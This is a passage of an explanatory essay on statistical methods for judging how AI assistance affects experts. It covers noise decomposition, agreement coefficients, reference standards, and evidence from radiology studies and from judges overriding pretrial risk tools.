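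Suppose the mean rating on a ten-point scale is 5. If a film averages 1 point above the mean and an expert averages 1 point below it, the model predicts that this expert will give the film a 5, but the expert gives it a 7. The extra 2 points could be the expert's lasting reaction to films like this one, a passing error, or some of each. A single reading can't separate the two because it shows only their sum. If the expert sees the film again without being told it is a repeat, another 7 would make a lasting reaction more likely, while a 5 would suggest a passing error.

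Researchers can estimate the size of each kind of noise by having experts score the same cases more than once. When the same expert reads the same case twice, only the occasion changes, so any difference between the scores is occasion noise. Over many repeats, the average squared difference is twice the occasion variance, because each reading contributes its own error. In an invented study, the variance left after accounting for the experts and the cases is 3, and the squared difference between repeats averages 2. The occasion variance is therefore 1, and the pattern variance is the remaining 2. If experts remember their earlier answers, their repeated scores will be too similar, and some occasion noise will be counted as pattern noise.

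Subtracting each expert's average score removes level noise. Level noise probably explains much of the consistent gap between two of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Having one expert read a case twice and averaging the scores reduces occasion noise but leaves that expert's pattern noise unchanged. Averaging over several experts reduces all three kinds of noise. Borgohain and Mariathas divide the variation in HealthBench marks in a similar way.

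If an expert reads a case without AI and then with it, the second reading is not a repeat of the first, because the AI may have caused any change. Some papers still call this comparison "intra-reader agreement", including *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) and *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025). To find out whether AI makes experts more consistent with themselves, a study would need hidden repeats both with and without AI.

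### The reference standard

Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, but they need a reference standard to measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues used biopsy results. Goh and colleagues confirmed cancers by biopsy, and counted the other women as cancer-free if they had a benign biopsy or went two years without a cancer diagnosis. Where no such outcome exists, researchers use a panel of experts. Panel members should not also be readers in the study, because their readings would be scored partly against their own judgments. They should also not see the model output, which could bias the standard towards the model's answers.

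A panel's majority answer is a poor standard for scoring cases on which the panel is divided. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how this division affects scores. Suppose that 60% of experts give the majority answer on every case. Another expert with the same training also has a 60% chance of giving it, so their expected score is 60%. On 100 such cases, the probability that this expert scores 80% or more is about 16 in a million. If 90% of experts give the majority answer, the probability is 99%.

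The 60% is the expected score for a typical expert, not a limit, since someone who always sided with the majority would score 100%. Still, a specialist can look little better than a coin toss, which would score 50%. Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with five radiologists as the panel and three others as readers. The readers' average accuracy was 95% where the panel was unanimous and 63% where it split three to two. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low panel agreement.

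A flawed standard can also make AI assistance look better than it is. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. Measured against the labels in a public repository, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently and settled their differences in a meeting. This panel judged 23 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

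The AI had learned from labels in the same repository. If those labels contained systematic errors, a student who accepted one of those errors from the AI would have been marked correct. But the result doesn't prove that the repository was wrong. The panel's members often disagreed before their meeting, and they may have graded more severely. A real improvement is also harder to detect with 27 images than with 50. When the reference standard is an opinion, it is sensible to rerun the analysis with several standards, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

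### Agreement coefficients

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because one answer is common. The veterinary radiologists reported about 14% of the possible findings. Two people who each marked 14% of findings at random would agree 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²).

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

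kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two experts would agree if each kept the same overall share of yes and no answers but gave them at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two experts, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

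*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of experts, with categories or numerical scores, and with missing answers, so it suits studies in which each expert reads only some of the cases.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores, such as probabilities. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

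ICC = case variance / (case + expert + pattern + occasion variance)

Suppose the invented study, with a pattern variance of 2 and an occasion variance of 1, has a case variance of 4 and an expert variance of 1. The ICC is then 4/8, or 0.5. Another version of the ICC leaves out the expert variance because it measures only whether experts rank the cases alike, and this gives 4/7, or 0.57. A paper should therefore specify which version it uses.

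All these measures depend on the choice of cases. If the cases in the invented study had been more alike, with a variance of 1, the ICC would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 even though the experts were just as consistent. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so a study in which half the patients have cancer, such as the one in Singapore, may give a different kappa from ordinary screening with the same readers. Coefficients are safest to compare when they come from the same experts and the same cases.

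A change in kappa also needs a confidence interval. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for diagnosing brain and spinal cord tissue during surgery, drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of slides. It kept the readers' diagnoses with and without AI together for each slide, so each sample gave a new estimate of the change. The resulting interval shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of slides, but generalising to other readers would require resampling the readers as well.

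### Why agreement is not accuracy

In an invented example, two experts answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 cases, first without AI and then with it.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 0.34 |
| With AI | 30 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.78 |

Each expert says yes to 35 cases and no to 65 in both conditions. Chance agreement is therefore 0.35² + 0.65², or 0.545. Without AI, kappa is (0.70 − 0.545)/0.455, or 0.34. With AI, it is (0.90 − 0.545)/0.455, or 0.78.

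Suppose the experts' answers changed only on the 20 cases where they came to agree, and they agreed by adopting the AI's answer. When two experts split on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so they originally gave 20 correct answers out of 40 on these cases. If the AI was wrong on 12 of the 20, both experts are now wrong on those 12 and right on the other 8, which makes 16 correct answers. They have lost 4 correct answers out of 200 in total, so their mean accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points even though kappa has more than doubled.

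The same 90% agreement can also give a much lower kappa. If both experts had said yes to 3 cases and no to 87, and each had said yes to 5 cases where the other said no, kappa would have been only 0.32, because they would have agreed on 85% of cases by chance.

Agreement and accuracy often improve together. Pauling and colleagues asked seven radiologists to look for fractures in children with brittle bone disease, first without AI and then, eight weeks later, with it. With AI, the mean kappa between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74, and their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%. The AI alone was only 74.8% accurate, but it helped the radiologists rule out fractures that weren't there. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because all the radiologists used the AI in the second round.

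Experts can also converge on shared mistakes while becoming more accurate overall. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) measured pathologists' agreement with each other separately from their agreement with the reference standard. With AI, the mean kappa between pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74, while the mean kappa with the reference standard rose from about 0.68 to 0.73. Without AI, the pathologists agreed with the standard more than with one another, but this difference disappeared with it, as would happen if some of them were now making the same mistakes.

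A direct check is to count the answers the AI corrected and the answers it made wrong. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) does this in a crossover study of readers telling primary lung cancer from cancer that had spread from elsewhere. It separates errors the AI "rescued" from errors it "induced". It also splits each group into missed metastases and cancers wrongly called metastases, which matters when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

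### Whether assistance makes readers agree more

Ponsiglione and colleagues found no increase in agreement when readers saw AI findings. Six readers, ranging from residents to experts, rated prostate MRI scans of 100 patients on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion for cancer. Immediately after each rating, they saw the findings of a commercial AI and could revise their answer. Fleiss's kappa was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. For the intermediate rating of 3, where the readers agreed least, kappa fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The readers changed only 35 of their 600 ratings, so agreement could not change much.

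The paper also reports much higher kappas. Those above 0.95 compare each reader's ratings before and after seeing the AI, so they show how rarely readers changed their minds. Those between 0.81 and 0.90 compare two readers with similar experience, but they are weighted so that a gap of two points on the scale counts four times as much as a gap of one. In the overall figure of 0.584, every difference counts equally. The paper's discussion describes 0.584 and 0.573 as consistency within readers, although its results show that they measure agreement between readers.

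Ponsiglione and colleagues contrast their result with that of *A Novel Deep Learning Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System Improves the Accuracy* (Winkel, Tong and colleagues, 2021), which used the same AI platform. Seven radiologists read 100 prostate scans with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, and Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36 with AI. According to Ponsiglione and colleagues, these figures are for a threshold of 4 on the PI-RADS scale, so they measure agreement on whether a scan scored at least 4, while 0.584 measures agreement on the exact rating.

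Ponsiglione and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results, including the washout period, an older version of PI-RADS and the use of expert consensus as the reference standard. The first two could have affected agreement, but the reference standard could not, because a kappa between readers doesn't use one. Winkel and colleagues' readers also agreed much less to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

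Goh and colleagues report that AI improved agreement in their Singapore mammography study, but the evidence is weak. Kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents, from 0.59 to 0.62 among senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. None of these increases was statistically significant. It is also unclear what the kappas measure, because the researchers describe them as agreement within each group but report them under a heading about agreement between radiologists and the AI. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares two people at a time, and don't explain in their methods section how they combined the pairs among nine junior residents.

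Cipollari, Pecoraro and colleagues (2022), in *Biparametric prostate MRI*, found a similarly small change in agreement between one experienced and one inexperienced reader, from 0.38 to 0.41. Their agreement on whether a lesion was suspicious rose only from 0.40 to 0.41. The paper also reports each reader's kappa against an earlier report by a senior radiologist who had seen a fuller set of images.

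| Study | Whose answers the kappa compares | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | Six readers, exact prostate rating | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Winkel and colleagues | Seven radiologists, prostate rating of 4 or more | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Cipollari and colleagues | Two readers, prostate lesion rating | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Goh and colleagues | Junior residents, mammograms | 0.54 | 0.60 |
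| Pauling and colleagues | Pairs among seven radiologists, fractures | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* | Pairs of pathologists, tissue grades | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* | Five clinicians, hip fractures | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Some of the largest improvements in the literature don't belong in this table. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), junior radiologists' mean kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.60 with one model and to 0.71 with another, but this kappa compares each radiologist with the reference standard, so it is closer to a measure of accuracy. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) reports that agreement between readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72, measured by Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation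 that is not interchangeable with kappa.

Agreement rose in most of these studies, but the size of the increase varied widely, and an average would be meaningless because the studies used different tasks and kinds of kappa. The timing of the AI output may explain some of the variation. Ponsiglione and colleagues' readers saw it just after giving their own answers, and they seldom revised them, as was also true of the veterinary radiologists who answered first. In the veterinary study, Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the output at once and 0.49 among those who answered first. Because the radiologists reported about 14% of findings, that gap corresponds to only about 1.5 percentage points of raw agreement. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the people in the two groups, which had only 11 and 8 members.

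## Estimating which experts an output helps or harms

A hospital may know that its radiologists agree more when they use a program, but not which of them read more accurately with it. To find out, it has to estimate the program's effect on each radiologist by comparing their accuracy with and without the output. The largest study of this kind is the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues re-analysed one radiologist at a time.

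### The chest X-ray experiment

The cases came from 324 former patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI received only the X-ray and gave probabilities for 15 findings, including fluid around the lung, a rib fracture and whether the X-ray was abnormal overall. Yu and colleagues used readings from 140 radiologists, each of whom took part in one of two designs.

Teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, supplied 107 of the radiologists. Each read 60 cases: 15 with the X-ray alone, 15 with the clinical history added, 15 with the AI's probabilities added and 15 with both. The researchers randomly assigned the cases and the order of the conditions. Each radiologist read each case only once, so the 30 cases they read with the AI were different from the 30 they read without it.

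The other 33 worked for VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam. They read the same 60 cases four times, once in each condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart. There was little sign that memory affected the later readings. Radiologists moved towards the AI's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Agarwal and colleagues' own analysis covers 227 radiologists: 159 in the first design, the same 33 in the second, and another 35 who read 50 cases without AI and then reread them with it. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference to their results.

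### Why the average gain was close to zero

Agarwal and colleagues' main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which was 1 for present and 0 for absent. The average error with the X-ray alone was 0.226. Adding the AI changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true average effect could plausibly be a small increase or decrease in error. Adding the clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%.

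The AI had plenty to offer, since by itself it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They didn't ignore it either. With the AI's output, their probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's than without it. To explain why this didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

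Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so an output with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplied a radiologist's odds by only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

Underweighting can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between what the AI and the radiologist have each seen. Suppose a radiologist suspects an uncommon disease because of a shadow on the film, and the AI gives a probability of 0.3. That is higher than for most patients, but it may be low for a patient with such a shadow, in which case it should reduce the suspicion. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would treat it as further evidence of disease. When the AI's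 probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, whereas applying Bayes' rule would have lowered them.

The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities for systematic over- and underestimation. The two weights were then almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.62, but the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted better than the other models. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues updated the analysis with a different machine-learning method and again found both errors.

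The average effect also depends on the reference standard. The table shows the effect for readers without the clinical history. A positive number means that the AI increased their error.

| Reference standard | Change in error with AI | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's yes-or-no answer | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Panel's average probability | −0.006 | 0.003 |
| Other participants' unaided readings, with history | +0.008 | 0.004 |
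| Other participants' unaided readings, X-ray only | +0.019 | 0.004 |

The last two standards favour unaided readers, because they count a mistake that most unaided radiologists make as the right answer. By these standards, fewer than half of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI. The specialist panel is probably the better standard, but the average effect is positive under one version of it and negative under the other.

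### Separating real differences from chance

Yu and colleagues defined the effect of assistance as a radiologist's unaided error minus their assisted error, so a positive number means the radiologist's error was lower with assistance. They measured error against the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over all 15 findings.

Part of the variation in these measured effects is chance, and the largest gains and losses are the most likely to owe something to luck. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the group's mean:

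estimate = mean + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (raw effect − mean)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across radiologists, and s² is the squared standard error of one radiologist's raw effect. The raw effects vary because of both real differences and chance, so subtracting the average s² from the variance of the raw effects gives an estimate of τ².

In an invented example, the mean effect is 0, the raw effects have a variance of 4 and s² is 3 for everyone, so τ² is 1. A radiologist with a raw gain of 3 points gets an estimate of 1/(1 + 3) × 3, or 0.75. If the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, there is still about a one in five chance that the AI harms this radiologist.

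The method works poorly for rare findings. A radiologist who correctly gives a probability of zero on every film has no variation in error, so the calculated standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated individual effects on single findings only where the finding was present in more than 10% of cases.

### Whether the differences are substantial

After shrinkage, the effects Yu and colleagues estimated ranged from a loss of 1.30 points to a gain of 1.44. They call this variation substantial and support the claim by comparing radiologists above and below the median effect. The upper half gained 0.472 points on average and the lower half lost 0.357, also after shrinkage (p = 3.5 × 10⁻³⁴ for the difference).

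That p-value is not evidence of real differences, because sorting people by their effects guarantees a gap between the two halves. Sorting 136 random numbers from a bell curve in the same way would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻³¹. Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem. If it pulls every estimate towards the mean by the same proportion, the gap and the spread within each half shrink together, and the p-value stays the same. Yu and colleagues also describe the gap as 232%, which is 0.828 divided by the lower half's loss of 0.357. Dividing by a number so close to zero makes almost any gap look large.

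The split is more useful as a benchmark, which is how Yu and colleagues use it. A perfect predictor of who benefits could separate two groups by about 0.8 points. The differences that remain after shrinkage are some evidence of real variation, since the formula would give everyone the same estimate if τ² were zero. A stronger test would be whether the AI's effect on a radiologist in half of their cases predicts its effect in the other half.

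The differences between radiologists working alone help show whether differences of this size matter. The table gives the interquartile range, the gap between the radiologist a quarter of the way up the ranking and the one three-quarters of the way up. Sensitivity is the share of present findings that a radiologist detects, and specificity is the share of absent findings that they correctly rule out.

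| Measure | Range in unaided performance | Range in the effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error, 0–100 scale | 1.95 points | 0.80 points |
| Sensitivity | 15.3 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
| Specificity | 4.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

The variation in the AI's effect on error is therefore about 40% as large as the variation in unaided error, enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues. For sensitivity, the ratio is only about an eighth. Averaging over 15 findings may also hide bigger differences, because radiologists make few errors on the rare ones. When radiologists judged whether a film was abnormal at all, the AI's effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

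A more accurate probability only helps a patient if it changes what someone does. Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' follow-up recommendations to estimate how each one weighed false positives against misses. For the two broad findings, the middle half of these estimates corresponds to decision thresholds from 21% to 56%, although some of that spread is noise. If the AI correctly raises three radiologists' probability estimates from 30% to 40%, one with a threshold of 35% would change their recommendation, but those with thresholds of 21% and 56% would not.

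### Trying to predict who benefits

If a hospital could predict who benefits from the AI, it wouldn't have to test everyone. Yu and colleagues tried three characteristics from a survey that 136 of the radiologists completed: more than six years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the overall effect, alone or together.

To test them together, Yu and colleagues fitted a model to half of the radiologists, used it to predict the effects for the other half, and then swapped the halves. This way, the model can't seem accurate just because it fitted chance patterns in the people it is tested on. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.070 points on average, and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.091.

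These results rule out a predictor anywhere near as good as the perfect one, but they don't show that experience is irrelevant. The 95% confidence interval for each group extends about 0.3 points on either side of the group's average, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The split at six years of experience also puts a radiologist with seven years in the same group as one with thirty.

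### Regression to the mean and split sampling

The least accurate radiologists may plausibly gain the most from the AI because they have the most room to improve, but plotting each radiologist's gain against their unaided error is a misleading way to test this. The gain is unaided error minus assisted error, so bad luck in the unaided readings makes a radiologist look both less skilled and more helped by the AI. Their luck will probably be more ordinary in the assisted readings, so they will seem to improve even if the AI did nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

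If the AI has no effect on anyone, and luck in the two sets of readings is unrelated, the plot will still have a slope of:

false slope = variance due to luck / (variance in true skill + variance due to luck)

If, for example, luck had a variance of 1 and skill a variance of 2, the false slope would be 1/3. A radiologist with 3 points more unaided error would then appear to gain 1 point more from an AI that has no effect.

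Yu and colleagues deliberately ran this flawed analysis and found a highly significant coefficient of 0.357, which would have suggested that the AI helps weaker radiologists most. They then used *split sampling*, which measures skill and gain on different cases. When they calculated the gain on one unaided case, they measured the radiologist's skill from all of that radiologist's other unaided cases, so bad luck on that case no longer affected the measure of skill. They repeated this for every case so that they could use all the data.

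With split sampling, the coefficient was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Radiologists with the lowest unaided errors lost about 0.3 points with the AI, those in the middle gained about 0.6, and those with the highest errors lost about 0.4, though the last figure is very uncertain. Three of the 15 findings gave significant results when tested separately, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. Without such a correction, 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

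Split sampling leaves a smaller problem, which is that luck in the measure of skill makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the slope by the share of variation in measured skill that comes from true skill. In the invented example that share is 2/3, so a measured slope of 0.2 would become 0.3.

Regression to the mean may also affect one of Agarwal and colleagues' results. They report that the AI helped when radiologists were uncertain and did harm when they were confident that a finding was absent. They grouped readings by the radiologist's unaided probability, then compared errors with and without AI. Most patients don't have the finding, so readings with very low probabilities will mostly have small errors, partly through luck, and a second reading would tend to be worse even without AI. Grouping readings by the AI's probability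 avoids this problem, because that probability doesn't depend on the radiologist's luck. Grouping people by job title, as studies of junior and senior readers do, also avoids it.

Unaided skill did predict who was most accurate *with* the AI. Average assisted error rose from about 8 points among the radiologists with the lowest unaided errors to about 15 among those with the highest. A hospital that wants the most accurate reader for an AI-assisted case should still choose someone who reads accurately without AI.

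### The effect of the AI's errors

The gap between the AI and the panel on a case predicted the AI's effect better than anything about the radiologist did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, as it was in about four in five readings, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by 16.8 points. Gaps that large occurred in fewer than one reading in 500, but one among a radiologist's 30 assisted films could shift their average on that finding by more than half a point.

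The direction of the error mattered too.

| AI's probability compared with the panel's | Average gain for radiologists, in points |
|---|---|
| 60–80 points too low | −3.6 (very uncertain) |
| 40–60 points too low | +2.1 |
| 20–40 points too low | +2.7 |
| Up to 20 points too low | +2.5 |
| Up to 20 points too high | +0.4 |
| 20–40 points too high | −2.9 |
| 40–60 points too high | −5.0 |
| 60–80 points too high | −7.0 |
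| More than 80 points too high | −16.8 |

Even an AI probability 40 points too low could help radiologists, probably because their own probabilities tended to be too high. For the two broad findings, they gave an average probability of 23%, while the panel judged the finding present in only 15% of cases. A low AI output would pull their probabilities down towards the panel's judgment, even if the output itself was too low.

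Yu and colleagues caution against attributing these patterns to a psychological mechanism, because the AI did not make its errors at random. The films it got badly wrong may have been unusual in ways that also affected the radiologists. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since anyone who moves towards a probability far from the panel's will usually end up further from the panel's. The pattern also varied between findings. For pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), radiologists gained more when the AI was less accurate.

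### What the public data add

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the full data, which anyone can now use to examine these questions. The dataset contains all 227 radiologists' assessments of 104 possible findings, although the AI gave probabilities for only a few of them. It includes each panel member's separate answers, so researchers can build other reference standards. It also includes both sets of readings from the 35 radiologists who read the same 50 cases twice. Every click and slider movement is recorded with its time, so researchers could test whether radiologists who look at the film for longer before entering a probability use the AI better.

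Moehring and colleagues report that the average radiologist in the dataset has 22 years of experience, while Yu and colleagues report a median of six years for the people they studied. The groups are not identical, and a few very experienced people can raise an average well above the median, but a gap this wide in the survey data is worth checking before anyone uses experience as a predictor again.

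Patel's later paper, *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, analyzes decisions instead of probabilities. Across 40,285 recommendations in the dataset, radiologists with AI were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than those with only the clinical history. This fits Yu and colleagues' estimates, in which the AI raised every radiologist's sensitivity by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points but lowered some radiologists' specificity. However, Patel's result is an average, so it doesn't show which radiologists became too cautious.

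Agarwal and colleagues also estimated b and d separately for each radiologist, with shrinkage, and found that the values centred near those for the whole group. A hospital could use individual weights like these to learn why a radiologist gains little from the AI, which it can't learn from a single score for the effect of assistance. A radiologist who barely adjusts their assessment towards the AI's needs different training from one who counts the same shadow twice.

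### Measuring the effect in a hospital

Yu and colleagues found no reliable predictor, so they recommend testing each radiologist directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients, before deciding who should have the AI. The shrinkage formula shows how much testing this could take. With the invented s² of 3, a radiologist's own result gets a weight of only 0.25. Suppose that s² came from 60 readings, half of them with AI. Because s² is inversely proportional to the number of readings, 180 readings would raise the weight to 0.5, and 540 would raise it to 0.75. At the experiment's average of 2.8 minutes per case, 540 readings would take each radiologist about 25 hours.

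Using the same films with and without AI should reduce the number needed. But even a precise estimate may go out of date. The experiment couldn't show whether radiologists get better at using the AI as they see more cases, and a new version of the program will make different errors.

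## Testing whether experts' overrides improve decisions

Yu and colleagues could compare each radiologist's readings with and without the AI. Researchers can seldom make this comparison in courts, because a city usually gives its risk tool to every judge at once. But court records show when a judge overrode the tool and what the released defendants did afterward, and researchers have used them to test whether overrides make decisions better or worse.

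### How much judges differ in following the same tool

Anwar and colleagues found that when a pretrial risk tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation help predict how often the judge will follow the tool, but the characteristics the researchers observed leave half of the variation unexplained.

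Virginia's judges vary even more. The state's sentencing instrument identifies low-risk drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison or jail, and recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment. In the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave 42% of these offenders an alternative sentence, but the rate for individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%. Some judges at the extremes may have sentenced only a few such offenders, or worked where little treatment was available.

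New York City's tool recommended release without bail for 88% of people from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). Judges granted it in 78% of misdemeanour cases, 42% of nonviolent felony cases and 25% of violent felony cases. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the rate for nonviolent felonies ranged from 39% in the lowest borough to 72% in the Bronx.

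Data Collaborative for Justice also found that the city's judges were more likely to follow a release recommendation when the person had no prior warrants, although the tool already accounted for criminal history. The judges may have been counting the same evidence twice. However, they could also produce this pattern by applying a stricter threshold than the tool's. The tool recommends release for people with a range of scores, and a strict judge will detain the riskiest of them, who tend to have more warrants. A researcher evaluating the overrides therefore has to separate the judges' strictness from their skill.

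### Separating skill from strictness

A judge may agree with the tool about who is riskiest but detain more people than it recommends because the judge sets a lower risk threshold for detention. Overrides test a judge's skill at prediction only when the judge disagrees with the tool about who is riskiest.

Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 90% with the lowest risk scores instead. Their measure is:

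effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested for a new crime before their case ends. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
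| Defendants released | 900 | 700 |
| Misconduct among them | 162 (18%) | 84 (12%) |
| Misconduct if the algorithm had chosen the same number | 144 (16%) | 84 (12%) |
| Effect of discretion | +2 points | 0 |

Judge B's misconduct rate is 6 points lower than judge A's, but 4 of those points come from releasing fewer people. Judge B may override many recommendations to release, but the algorithm would have done no better if it had also released 700 people. The other 2 points come from judge A's choice of whom to release, and amount to 18 more people who missed court or were rearrested.

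Suppose that 180 of the 1,000 people would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. Judge A detained 100 people, of whom 18 would have committed misconduct. This is the same 18% as in the whole group, so detaining 100 people at random would have done as well on average. The 100 people with the highest risk scores include 36 who would have committed misconduct.

Some overrides may be harmful even when the overall effect is zero. Judge B may have made some excellent overrides using private information and some bad ones that cancelled them out.

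### Filling in the missing outcomes

This comparison requires outcomes that nobody observed, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judge detained. Assuming that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same score could mislead researchers, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues instead tried assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have behaved badly. This only narrowed the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to between 0% and 98%.

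They found a better answer in the way the court assigns cases. Judges there work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to chance once the researchers adjust for the shift. This is called *quasi-random assignment*. It means that the judges see similar defendants on average, so a lenient judge's results are evidence about the people whom a strict judge detained. The calculation has four steps:

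1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group.
3. Repeat this for other scores. If 80% of defendants fall at or below a score, the estimate for that group is the algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases 80%. Joining these points gives its misconduct rate at any release rate.
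4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, allowing for the luck in each judge's results.

For example, if judges who released 80% of a group saw 13% misconduct and those who released 90% saw 13.5%, the line would reach 14% at full release. The line doesn't have to extend far when some judges release nearly everyone in the group, as happened at the lower scores.

### How the judges compared with the algorithm

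The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of its detention recommendations and 12% of its release recommendations.

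The study's 2025 published version reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the judges did no better than chance. The 2023 working paper gives the same shares and adds that 69% of judges did worse than a random release rule. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The standard error is 6 percentage points for the 90% figure and 14 for the 69% figure, so the comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm.

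Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, meaning they missed court or were rearrested. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would have lowered this rate to an estimated 14.7%. But it would have raised the number of people who committed misconduct, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. About 132 of every 1,000 defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 147 if all 1,000 had been released.

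These figures also imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among the people the judges released, but this estimate is very imprecise. The standard error of 1 point on the 14.7% becomes about 6 points for the detained group, because that group is only 17% of defendants. The detained defendants could easily have been as risky as the released ones, or somewhat riskier.

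The differences between judges partly persist from earlier cases to later ones, so they are not just luck. Angelova and colleagues used the first half of each judge's cases to predict how the judge would compare with the algorithm in the second half. Each extra point of predicted misconduct corresponded to 0.69 extra points in the second half, with a standard error of 0.27.

### What the skilled judges do differently

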